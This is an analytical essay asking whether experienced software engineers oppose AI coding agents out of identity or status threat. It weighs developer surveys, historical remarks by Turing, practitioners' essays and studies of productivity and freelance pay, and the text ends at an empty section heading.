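# Professional Identity, Status Threat and Opposition to AI among Senior Technical Workers

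## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Software engineers have had AI tools that write code since the early 2020s. The newest of these tools, coding agents, plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with limited supervision. Most professional engineers now use them, but some of the most experienced remain hostile. A common explanation is that AI takes away what other people respect these engineers for.

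The hypothesis is that when AI does work that used to mark someone as an expert, that person expects to lose standing and therefore opposes AI.

Each link can fail separately. An agent might do the expert's work and leave the expert as respected as before, because somebody still has to judge what the agent produced. An engineer might expect to lose standing and respond by learning the tools faster than anyone else in the office. An engineer might also oppose AI after watching it break a live system, without thinking about rank. Most of the difficulty is in the third link, the "therefore", because it is a claim about why people do what they do, whereas researchers can more or less observe or ask about the first two.

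Survey researchers usually define "senior" as having ten or more years of professional experience, or holding a post at staff level or above (a staff engineer ranks above a senior engineer but does not necessarily manage anyone). Their definitions vary, which matters when their results disagree.

### Software work in late 2026

The first link is the easiest to grant, at least for writing code. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents opened 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) in September 2026 (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. The same survey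 put the AI-generated share of new code at 47% (Cross 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*).

Engineers are left mostly with directing and reviewing, and they aren't comfortable with the reviewing. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, with sponsorship from a company that sells AI code review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote, so some of the judging has begun to move to agents too.

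### Identity, status and pay

Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are that comes from the work they do and the skills it takes. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a "constellation of attributes, skills, functions, beliefs, values, motives, and experiences", but the core is the same. Status, unlike identity, needs an audience. It is the respect and deference that other people give, here for expertise.

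The standard account of identity threat comes from the organisational scholar Jennifer Petriglieri, whose *Under Threat* (2011) defines it as an experience that a person appraises as indicating "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". AI coding tools could do any of these harms. They could lower the value of being a good programmer, if anyone can now get a good program, and they could change what the word "programmer" means. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners doubted both the worth of their expertise and whether their new work was authentic to the profession they had spent years learning. The harm to enactment is the clearest, because an engineer who spends the day reading an agent's output no longer gets to write code.

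The word "appraises" in that definition means that the harm need not have happened and that two people can read the same event differently. Heather Vough, a management scholar who helped develop a scale for measuring identity threat, says in George Mason University's *What happens when you can't be yourself at work* (2023) that the same conditions may threaten one member of a group and leave another untroubled.

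Status threat is the expectation of losing standing relative to others. An expert can therefore lose standing without getting worse at the job, if novices get better. Material interest is a separate concept, meaning a stake in pay, employment or bargaining power.

An engineer with fifteen years' experience thinks of herself as someone who finds bugs that others can't, and that is part of her professional identity. Her status is her colleagues' habit of bringing her every hard bug in a payments system and deferring to her in design meetings. Then an AI agent starts fixing the bugs. If she feels that fixing them was the point of being an engineer, she is under identity threat, even if nobody else has noticed the change. If she expects her colleagues to stop coming to her, she faces status threat. If she expects the company to lay her off, her material interest is at stake, and she can fear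 that even if her pride is intact. A promotion and a raise to supervise ten agents would settle the question of pay without changing how she feels about the craft.

In practice, concerns about status and material interest mix, since most companies pay people more when they respect them more. Even in an article about identity, LeadDev's *Managing the AI-driven developer identity crisis* (2026), the transformation coach Amy Chiang traced resistance to fear for one's job and financial stability, which is a purely material interest.

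A threat to identity doesn't have to lead to opposition either. Petriglieri described two kinds of response. Some people protect the identity by disparaging the source of the threat, hiding the identity, or trying to show others its worth. Others restructure it by caring less about it, changing what it means, or giving it up. Only disparagement looks much like opposition to AI. An engineer who decides that the real craft was always design, and that typing was incidental, has changed the identity's meaning and may well be an enthusiastic user of agents. A later article with almost the same title, *Under threat* (2021), looked at threats to occupational identity in particular. It argued that they produce negative emotion but also lead people to seek feedback on their work, which is closer to adapting than to resisting.

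### What counts as opposition

People who write about "resistance to AI" run together at least six behaviours:

- distrust of output, meaning a belief that the code is often wrong or hard to check
- non-use, declining to work with the tools
- hidden use, working with them and keeping quiet about it
- internal objection, arguing inside a company against a tool, a mandate or a way of measuring people
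- project bans, rules by which a software project (often an open-source one, where volunteers maintain public code) refuses AI-written contributions
- public campaigning, from essays and open letters to demands for legislation

Hidden use belongs on the list even though the person has in one sense accepted AI. It shows that they expect disapproval from somebody, and it makes the other measurements unreliable, since people who say they don't use AI may be using it secretly.

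A finding about one of these behaviours may not hold for another, because they differ in who does them, what people give up to do them and who is watching. Distrust is a belief that may be accurate, and the LeadDev survey suggests people can hold it while using agents heavily. Nine in ten developers use agents every week, so non-users are now a small and probably unusual group, and their reasons may not explain much about the far larger number who use agents and grumble. Only someone with authority over a project can impose a ban, and that person may be thinking mainly of the hours volunteers spend reading bad submissions. Campaigners are fewer still and are self-selected.

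In interviews with LeadDev, developers said they objected to AI mandates and the metrics that came with them, not to the tools themselves. A manager could easily mistake that objection for resistance to AI.

The status hypothesis predicts different things for different behaviours. Quietly declining to use a tool does nothing for a person's reputation, because nobody sees it. Disparaging the tool in public might defend the worth of the old skill. Hiding one's use of AI could also protect standing if colleagues think less of people who rely on it, but this involves using the tool, not avoiding it.

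### From Turing to Vella

The suspicion that clever people would resent clever machines is about as old as the computer. In February 1947 Alan Turing, the mathematician who had designed a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, told the London Mathematical Society that such a machine would divide the people around it into servants, who would feed it cards, and masters, who would write its instructions, as programmers do now. He expected the machine eventually to take over the work of both, but thought the masters might refuse to give up theirs. In that case, he warned, they would "surround the whole of their work with mystery and make excuses".

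Turing returned to the theme in 1950, in the paper that proposed what is now called the Turing test. One objection he considered, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He put this down to a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and expected the feeling to be strong "in intellectual people, since they value the power of thinking more highly". He offered no refutation, writing that "consolation would be more appropriate".

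In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing predicted that attempts to build intelligent machines would meet strong opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". He thought this fear was probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

Turing's remarks mix two motives. Those from 1947 and 1951 are about jobs, which are a material interest. The 1950 remark is about self-regard, but the rank at stake is humanity's place above everything else, whereas the modern hypothesis concerns one engineer's place above another. He was also forecasting, partly in jest, before there was any resistance to study.

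By 2024, *The Art of Scaling GenAI in Software*, a report by the consultancy BCG, had described senior developers, whom their peers treat as role models, dismissing generative AI tools and swaying their teams against them. The report also mentioned a worry about replacement, but attributed it to "some developers" without specifying their seniority.

The idea takes its present name from *The Software Engineering Identity Crisis*, a March 2025 essay by Annie Vella, a distinguished engineer at the bank Westpac New Zealand. Vella argues that engineers had long insisted their profession was about much more than coding, yet as the industry handed requirements to product owners, design to architects and testing to quality engineers, they put their pride into the code that was left. "We became masters of our code, proud wielders of a modern magic," she wrote, and AI now threatened to take that away.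 She expected a few hundred readers, but the essay got more than 65,000 views. That is decent evidence that many engineers recognised the feeling she described, though an engineer can recognise it and still use AI tools.

The essay is more about identity than rank. Vella discusses rank a year later, talking to LeadDev about the pride of topping the leaderboard on HackerRank, a site that scores programmers on puzzles, and how little that is worth once an agent can do the same on command.

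In a later conference talk, *The Specialisation Trap*, Vella (2026) suggested that AI feels like a threat to engineers whose jobs have shrunk to writing code, and like a superpower to those who have also done requirements, design and operations. She presented this as a theory she was still developing. Her survey of 158 engineers in 28 countries was not designed to test it, and because all of them already used AI, it provides no evidence about engineers who refuse to. If she is right, breadth of experience determines who feels threatened. Long careers offer more chances to gain that breadth, so the most senior people might resist AI least, which would fit the hypothesis less well.

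By March 2026 the idea had reached the general press. *Business Insider* called coding "long a source of status and identity", in a passage reproduced in Conffab's *AI Is Creating an Identity Crisis for Software Engineers* (2026). In an accompanying note, Conffab described an event a year earlier where very experienced engineers had been more sceptical of AI than the organisers expected, and wondered whether their scepticism had been a defence mechanism. The technology writer Anil Dash thought coders were rarely averse to change, but that this change came "closer to people's sense of self-worth and identity". Dash (2026) then gave a separate reason for anger, blaming "some of the most venal and irresponsible leaders in the history of business".

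### Allsopp's comparison with Kuhn

The most elaborate version is *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions*, published by Web Directions on 2 March 2026 and written by John Allsopp, who runs its conferences for developers. The title refers to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work for long periods within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions about what counts as a problem and as a good answer. Results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies, accumulate until the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm displaces the old. Allsopp comes very close to stating the hypothesis when he writes that the most accomplished practitioners resist "precisely because their expertise is founded on the assumptions being displaced".

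On this account, software's old paradigm is that humans write code for other humans to read. The profession built "career paths, hiring practices, status hierarchies, conference circuits, book deals, open source reputations" on that paradigm. The anomaly is the programmer Geoff Huntley's technique of running an agent in a loop, giving it the original prompt and its own last output each time. The loop produces working software without human code review, and the computing costs about $10 an hour, compared with roughly $150 for a developer.

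Allsopp then matches engineers' objections to five ways of defending a paradigm. The first is explaining anomalies away, as when engineers treat AI models' false statements as a permanent trait or judge the tools on a six-month-old trial. The second is what Kuhn called incommensurability, where some engineers use "quality" to mean well-crafted text and the other side uses it to mean a program that works. The third is reframing the issue by saying that writing code was never the bottleneck. The fourth is special pleading, as in the demand that developers regularly practise without AI, which nobody made about compilers. The fifth is gatekeeping, as in the complaint that AI's advocates have never built serious software. Allsopp sees an emotion beneath all five, and calls it grief in the case of an engineer with thirty-five years' experience who would have to "detach all emotion and passion from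 coding" to accept agents.

Allsopp is generous to these people and credits them with real expertise, but his essay is weak evidence about their motives. It relies on unattributed quotations from public posts, chosen by an early adopter of the tools, and Allsopp doesn't consider whether junior engineers raise the same objections. The Kuhnian frame also supports his side less than he supposes. He lists incommensurability among the old guard's defences and then declares that "the evidence is in", but for Kuhn both camps judge by their own standards.

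Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that coding agents raise coding productivity, but that the gains don't fully reach the firms' output because reviews take longer and more changes need revision. So the engineers who said that writing code wasn't the bottleneck were at least partly right about those firms. Allsopp replies that making code easier to produce will change the whole process, and he may be right. But his scheme doesn't distinguish objections that protect someone's standing from objections that are true, and an objection can be both.

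Armin Ronacher, creator of the widely used web framework Flask, is also an awkward case for Allsopp. Ronacher had as much invested in the old way of working as almost anyone. He began as a doubter, kept using the tools and changed his mind. Allsopp offers him as proof that conversion is possible. But his change of mind is equally good evidence that some senior scepticism was an ordinary judgement that the tools were not yet good enough, which Ronacher revised when they improved.

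## Are experienced engineers more opposed to AI than their juniors?

The status hypothesis assumes that experienced engineers are more hostile to AI than their juniors. Surveys show only a small difference, and it is larger in how often people use AI than in whether they like it.

### Attitudes by experience in 2025

The *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has the most detailed breakdown. About 33,000 people answered its AI questions. It grouped working developers by years of experience and put people still learning to code in a separate category. Each question had answers from around 2,800 learners, 6,300 developers with one to five years of work, 6,000 with five to ten, and 13,000 with ten or more.

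| Answer | Learners | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | 10+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable or very favourable to AI tools | 52.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| Unfavourable or very unfavourable | 26.3% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Somewhat or highly distrust the output | 43.9% | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Highly distrust the output | 19.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| Use AI tools daily | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.8% | 47.3% |
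| Don't use them and don't plan to | 19.5% | 12.3% | 13.1% | 16.5% |

About 60% of developers with ten or more years of work experience viewed AI tools favourably, compared with 63% of those with one to five years. About 20% of the experienced group and 19% of the early-career group viewed them unfavourably. The 3.2-point gap in favourable answers is very unlikely to be sampling noise, since its standard error is about 0.75 points, but the 1.2-point gap in unfavourable answers is only about twice its standard error. Most of the gap in favourable answers comes from experienced developers being more often indifferent or uncertain, which would be odd if they were defending their status. They also had the largest share of "very favourable" answers, 23.9% against 22.8% for early-career developers.

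The difference is clearer in refusal to use AI. Veterans were about a third more likely than early-career developers to say that they didn't use AI and had no plans to. But they were also more than twice as likely to say that they didn't use it yet but planned to (6.0% against 2.5%), so some of the veterans who weren't using AI were late adopters rather than opponents. Veterans also didn't judge the tools much more harshly. When Stack Overflow asked how well AI handled complex tasks, 18.0% of veterans and 11.7% of early-career developers said they didn't use it for such tasks or didn't know. Among the rest, just under 49% of each group rated it bad or very poor.

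Learners fit the status-threat hypothesis worst, because they have no professional standing to lose, yet they liked AI least and refused it most often. They plausibly have other reasons, since a tool that does the exercises for them could keep them from acquiring the skill, and they may wonder whether there will be a job at the end. If reasons unrelated to rank can produce the highest level of dislike in the survey, they could also produce some of the lower level found among veterans.

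Hostile developers may seem senior partly because so many developers are. About 2,260 of the working developers in the survey's three experience groups were "very unfavourable" to AI, and about 1,230 of them, or 54%, had ten or more years of work. But these veterans made up 51% of the three groups overall, so they were only slightly more likely than other developers to be very unfavourable. Veterans presumably also have more readers and more say over which tools a company buys, so people hear their complaints more.

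Stack Overflow also asked people to say in their own words whether "vibe coding", generating software from prompts to an AI model, was part of their professional work. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, 77.9% said no or emphatically no, compared with 75.9% of 55-to-64-year-olds. The share saying no does not rise with age, though it should if older programmers were rejecting vibe coding to protect an old craft. Age is, however, a cruder measure than experience.

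### Use and liking in 2026

All of that is from 2025, before coding agents became routine. In February 2026 Stack Overflow ran a smaller poll of almost 900 users, which it designed with OpenAI. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of mid-career and 56% of experienced developers. The gap between early-career and experienced developers had grown from 8 points to 12, but with so few respondents in each group, the growth could easily be noise. Daily use among experienced developers had risen by almost nine points.

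Stack Overflow's full *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) followed in October, with 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question about AI tools, 62% were favourable, up from 60% a year earlier. Unfavourable answers rose from 20.4% to 21.5%, while the neutral share shrank. Fewer than half of the participants answered this question, compared with more than two-thirds in 2025, so a two-point change doesn't mean much.

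These headline figures combine all respondents, so they don't show whether the seniority gap has closed. Researchers should be able to work out the split from the individual answers, which Stack Overflow has released and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) already uses. Comparisons with 2025 would need care, because the new survey no longer asks whether respondents are developers by profession, and Our World in Data had to substitute people who create code as a primary part of their job.

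Opinions of AI differ much more by frequency of use than by seniority. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of all respondents were favourable, compared with 71% of daily users. If about three-quarters of respondents were daily users, only about 35% of the rest would have been favourable, 36 points below daily users.

In 2025 veterans were 8.2 points less likely than early-career developers to use AI daily. By a rough calculation, if daily users are 36 points more favourable towards AI than other people, that difference in use alone would lower veterans' favourability by about 3 points (8.2% of 36). The actual gap was 3.2 points. The calculation mixes data from two years and relies on a guessed share of daily users, but any share between 70% and 80% gives a result between 2.5 and 3.7 points. Seniority therefore seems to go with using AI less,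 and using it less with liking it less, which leaves little of the gap to be explained by hostility specific to senior developers.

This doesn't settle whether veterans like AI less because they have used it less, or use it less because they dislike it. Only the second would support the status hypothesis. The trend over time suggests that using AI doesn't reliably make developers like it more. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, while favourable opinion fell from more than 70% in 2023 and 2024 to 60% in 2025.

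Management pressure can increase developers' use of AI without increasing their approval of it. The software company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries, and Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports that 52% used AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations. 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI and not on the quality of their work. A daily user in these surveys might therefore be enthusiastic about AI or might only be trying to satisfy an employer who tracks usage.

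### Distrust is a different thing

The surveys show veterans as more sceptical most consistently on trust. In 2025, 20.7% of veterans highly distrusted the accuracy of AI output, against 17.5% of early-career developers. Stack Overflow connected this to accountability, reasoning that people responsible for what goes into a live system need to check it.

It would be natural to ask whether that distrust has faded, and Stack Overflow's 2026 page seems to say it has, very dramatically. It reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. The comparison doesn't work, because the answer options changed. In 2025 people placed their trust in the accuracy of the output on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 they chose between conditions:

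- 48.0% trusted the output when they could easily verify it
- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions
- 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only
- 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions

The 87% combines everyone who trusted AI under any condition. A developer who checks every line could have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind.

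Even the 31% is doubtful, since the 2025 results show 32.7% of respondents trusting AI. It may have been confused with the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024, which was 31% according to the press release *Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

Whatever the true trend, distrust is poor evidence of opposition. Among veterans surveyed in 2025, 47.4% distrusted AI's output and 22.5% didn't use AI tools. Even if all the non-users distrusted the output, about a quarter of veterans distrusted it and used the tools anyway. In the developer survey for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 88% of the 1,095 respondents used AI at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted its output, so at least a third did both.

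Software architects, who design the overall structure of a system and have usually been in the trade for some time, were both more worried about AI agents than most users and more likely to use them daily than developers or students. *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow's report on a spring 2026 poll of its users, found that architects and students worried more than most about accuracy and security, while engineering managers worried less. Yet 52% of architects used agents every day, compared with 40% of developers and 38% of students.

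In the same poll, 47% of all respondents strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern, down from 57% the year before. This drop would be expected if people were judging the tools and the tools were improving, as happened with Armin Ronacher, though a minority could still hold views that better tools wouldn't change.

Surveys of this kind also provide very little evidence about more public forms of opposition, such as project bans and open letters. Seniors could be heavily overrepresented among the people behind these without changing any of the percentages above by much.

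### Years of work and rank

The status-threat hypothesis is about engineers who have standing to lose, and years of experience are a poor measure of standing. Half of the developers in Stack Overflow's breakdown by experience had ten years or more, so this group is hardly an elite. It includes engineers whom everybody consults and engineers who have quietly maintained the same internal tool for years. A title such as staff engineer is a better measure, because companies grant it at least partly in recognition of expertise.

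The order changes when engineers are compared by job title. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026) analysed answers from 906 readers of The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. The median respondent had 11 to 15 years of experience. Of all respondents, 55% regularly used AI agents, and the share was highest among engineers at staff level and above, at 63%.

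The lowest figure, 46%, belonged to team leads and engineering managers rather than juniors, so the result doesn't show that use rises steadily with seniority. The 906 respondents were also split among several job levels, so each percentage has a margin of error of several points. Orosz thought the differences between levels were fairly modest and wondered whether the most experienced engineers were also the most curious. They may also have more freedom to pick their own tools. Whatever the reason, the people with the most formal recognition as experts were not avoiding the technology that supposedly threatens them.

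Senior engineers were also benefiting from AI. The *AI Impact Report* (2026) from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, found that staff-level engineers saved more time than any other group of daily users in late 2025. A quarter later, juniors saved more, at 4.9 hours a week compared with 4.8 for staff-level engineers.

Older research by the training company Pluralsight offers better support for the idea that status matters. It used the term "AI Skill Threat" for developers' fear that their current skills will soon be obsolete, and found this fear more likely among engineers who believed strongly in competition and in demonstrating "innate brilliance". Those beliefs are much more closely related to a concern with rank than years of experience are, and juniors can hold them as firmly as veterans. But developers who felt threatened did not necessarily resist AI. In Data Centre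 Solutions' *74% of software developers are planning to upskill in AI-assisted coding*, a report on the same survey of more than 3,000 developers, 45% felt that AI threatened the value of their skills. Since 74% were planning to learn AI-assisted coding, at least 19% must have felt threatened and still planned to learn it.

### Who fills in these surveys

None of these samples is random. Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data points out, so programmers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are less likely to see it. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. The survey therefore probably misses some of the keenest AI users.

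This probably removes a larger share of enthusiasts from the junior group than from the senior group, which would distort the comparison between them. In the February poll, 36% of early-career developers went to AI first when learning something, compared with 29% of experienced developers, who were slightly more likely to start with technical documentation (30%). The true gap in favourability could therefore be wider than 3 points.

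Another bias could work in the opposite direction. Stack Overflow's early-career group contains only people who have found work. Those who haven't, and who might well blame AI, would be counted among the learners or be missing from the sample. LinearB, which sells tools for managing engineering teams, notes that new graduates are struggling to find entry-level jobs and that the share of 18-to-24-year-olds in Stack Overflow's sample has fallen since 2022.

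The Pragmatic Engineer sample leans towards enthusiasm. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) asked its readers to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a questionnaire about AI tools in return for a detailed report on them. A staff engineer who is sick of the subject has little reason to take part. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* similarly warns, about a poll of 7,258 web developers, that a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it and care about it. The 63% for staff engineers therefore best describes those who follow the field closely, and it may leave out the hostile ones altogether.

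### The fears of junior developers

Juniors would have good reason to avoid AI if fear of losing out drove people away from it. Adaptavist published further results from a survey of 1,000 developers in November 2026. *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and that three in ten said it was already harming their progression. They gave causes including the loss of hands-on learning and a squeeze on developers in mid-career. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026), written the same day and apparently about the same research, singles out junior workers as frightened for their long-term careers.

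These are mostly fears about getting and keeping a career, which is a material interest. Juniors have less reputation to protect, and their colleagues still see some value in their skill. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of IT professionals in a large European survey still thought learning to code was worthwhile.

Yet early-career developers were the heaviest daily users in both 2025 and February 2026. In Adaptavist's October results, 37% of developers worried that they could lose their job if they *didn't* use AI, so fear may push people towards the tools as easily as away from them. That pressure would be strongest on those with the least job security. An engineer with fifteen years' experience and a good reputation in the company can leave the agent switched off for a week, while a new hire on probation may not dare to. Some of the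 gap in daily use between veterans and juniors may therefore reflect who can safely refuse. In that case, the veterans' standing would protect their choice to refuse rather than motivate it.

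## Does AI in fact reduce the standing of experts?

Experts who expect AI to lower their standing could be right. That depends on how much AI helps experts and how much it helps novices.

Suppose an expert produces 10 units of work a day and a novice 5, and both start using the same tool.

| AI adds | Expert | Novice | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 10% for the expert, 60% for the novice | 11 | 8 | 1.4 | 3 |
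| 100% for both | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100% for the expert, 20% for the novice | 20 | 6 | 3.3 | 14 |

Suppose an expert produces twice as much as a novice. If AI raises her output by 10% and the novice's by 60%, her lead shrinks although she produces more than before. This is skill compression, a narrowing of the performance gap between strong and weak workers who use the same tool. If AI doubles what both produce, she still produces twice as much as the novice, and the gap in units widens. If it raises her output by 100% and the novice's by only 20%, her lead grows in both ratio and units.

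Respect might not track either measure. Colleagues take hard bugs to an expert because they can't fix them themselves. When AI doubles everyone's output, the novice produces 10 units, as much as the expert did before, and may no longer need her help with the problems she used to solve. People may then consult her less even though her lead has grown.

Researchers can't easily observe respect, so most of the evidence concerns output, hiring and pay.

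### Assistants that suggest

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare staff who had it with those who did not yet have it. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices. A literature review, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), gives the sample as 5,179 people and notes that the tool did not significantly help the most skilled. In the example above, a 34% gain for the novice and none for the expert would raise the novice's output from 5 to 6.7 units and leave the expert's at 10, so the ratio between them would fall from 2 to 1.5.

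The researchers also analysed the text of the conversations and found that less-skilled staff began to write more like the skilled ones. This suggests that the assistant was passing on the best workers' habits. If so, those workers lost some of their distinction, because the company could now give their know-how to everybody. Top performers may even do worse with such a tool. In a field experiment on customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found signs that AI disrupted their workflows.

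Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern among management consultants. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an anonymous guide to this research, reports that 758 consultants took part, and that those who started below average improved by 43% with GPT-4, compared with 17% for those above average. Those gains would bring the ratio in the example down to about 1.6. However, on a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. Someone has to recognize such tasks, and an expert is presumably better placed to do so.

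The largest trial in software development covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and randomly gave some of them an AI coding assistant. Output rose by 26% on average. According to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the gain went to junior developers, and seniors who knew their codebase gained little or nothing.

Other studies of developers disagree about how AI affects seniors. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found six papers that considered experience. Juniors generally seemed to benefit more, but different papers reported that seniors gained less, had no significant gain, lost productivity, or were the only ones to gain.

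The best-known evidence that AI can slow experts down comes from a trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers in the trial completed tasks about 20% more slowly with AI. METR started another experiment that August with newer tools and more developers, but a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR therefore regards the new data as unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. So the 2025 figure is out of date, and the refusals are a sign that developers now find the tools useful.

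### Agents that do the work

Those studies, except METR's second experiment, largely tested assistants, which propose text or code for a person to accept. Experience could matter more with coding agents, whose work the person mainly directs and reviews.

According to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that used Cursor, an AI code editor, with 8 that did not. Weekly code merges (changes added to the shared codebase) rose by 39% after Cursor made its agent the default, and the rate at which developers later reversed changes did not rise significantly. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code 6% more often. Less experienced workers had accepted more code from autocomplete, the older kind of tool.

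The experienced users in this study accepted more of the agent's code, which suggests that they were getting code they could use. The study doesn't directly show who gained most, because accepting more code is not the same as producing more with it, and the 39% figure is for whole organisations. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which is Cursor's own account of the study, reports that experienced users also planned more before coding.

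Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of agents by level of expertise. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and who corrected whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if it was judged to have met its goal and there was hard evidence of this, such as passing tests.

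Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare people doing similar work of similar estimated value in the same month. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts, compared with 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

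*Who the Agent Rewards* interprets this as evidence that agents widen the gap between experts and beginners. The data can't show that, because Anthropic didn't measure how the same people would have done without an agent. Suppose that novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 10%. Agents would then have widened the gap from 9 percentage points to about 18, but cut the ratio of expert to novice success rates from 10 to about 2. Anthropic also sells the tool. Its models rated both the users' expertise and the success of their sessions, so a user whose session was going smoothly might have looked more expert.

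The narrow gap between intermediates and experts matters more for senior engineers, because their rivals are mostly competent colleagues with a few years of experience, not complete beginners. In Anthropic's data, people with a working grasp of the problem get most of the benefit, and mastery adds only a little. If that holds generally, engineers whose reputations rest on being much better than their competent colleagues have reason to worry about their standing.

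Novices' gains may also be shallow. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had people write code with an agent, then asked them questions about it and had them extend it without help. Agents helped them finish the original task, but they understood the code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. A team whose members can produce code they don't understand still needs someone who understands it. However, employers would usually let people keep using the agent when extending the code.

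### What clients pay for

Freelance marketplaces offer a closer measure of standing, because clients there choose among strangers based on their records. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest, and compared workers in occupations exposed to AI with others before and after tools such as ChatGPT appeared. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports that affected freelancers became 1.2% less likely to get any work in a given month and took 4.7% fewer jobs.

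INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), the publisher's announcement of the study in the journal *Organization Science*, reports that freelancers with higher past earnings lost more, with each additional 1% in past earnings associated with a further 0.5% drop in jobs and a further 1.7% drop in monthly income. Skill compression would produce this pattern, since clients have less reason to pay extra for the best worker if an average one with ChatGPT can do the job. In their working paper, however, the researchers called the evidence about top freelancers suggestive and found the clearest short-term effects in writing, not in programming.

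Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested the idea on newer data from 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each worker would get, using the worker's hourly rate and signs of "human capital", such as education, work history, skills and client ratings. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

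In the job categories most exposed to AI, the contribution of the human-capital signals fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Workers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage in winning contracts, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. The effects were largest at the end of the period, but the loss is modest so far. The method is limited because Siddiq and Zhang saw most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026 and could not include people who had closed their accounts. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct measurement of people paying less attention to expertise.

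Upwork's own figures look better for programmers. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that freelancers who spent at least a quarter of their work on coding were earning 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, and that clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. Inflation could account for much of that rise if Upwork didn't adjust for it. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a study of a large freelancing platform, found that posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Economists have a model in which jobs become fewer while the remaining ones pay better.

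### Autor and Thompson's model

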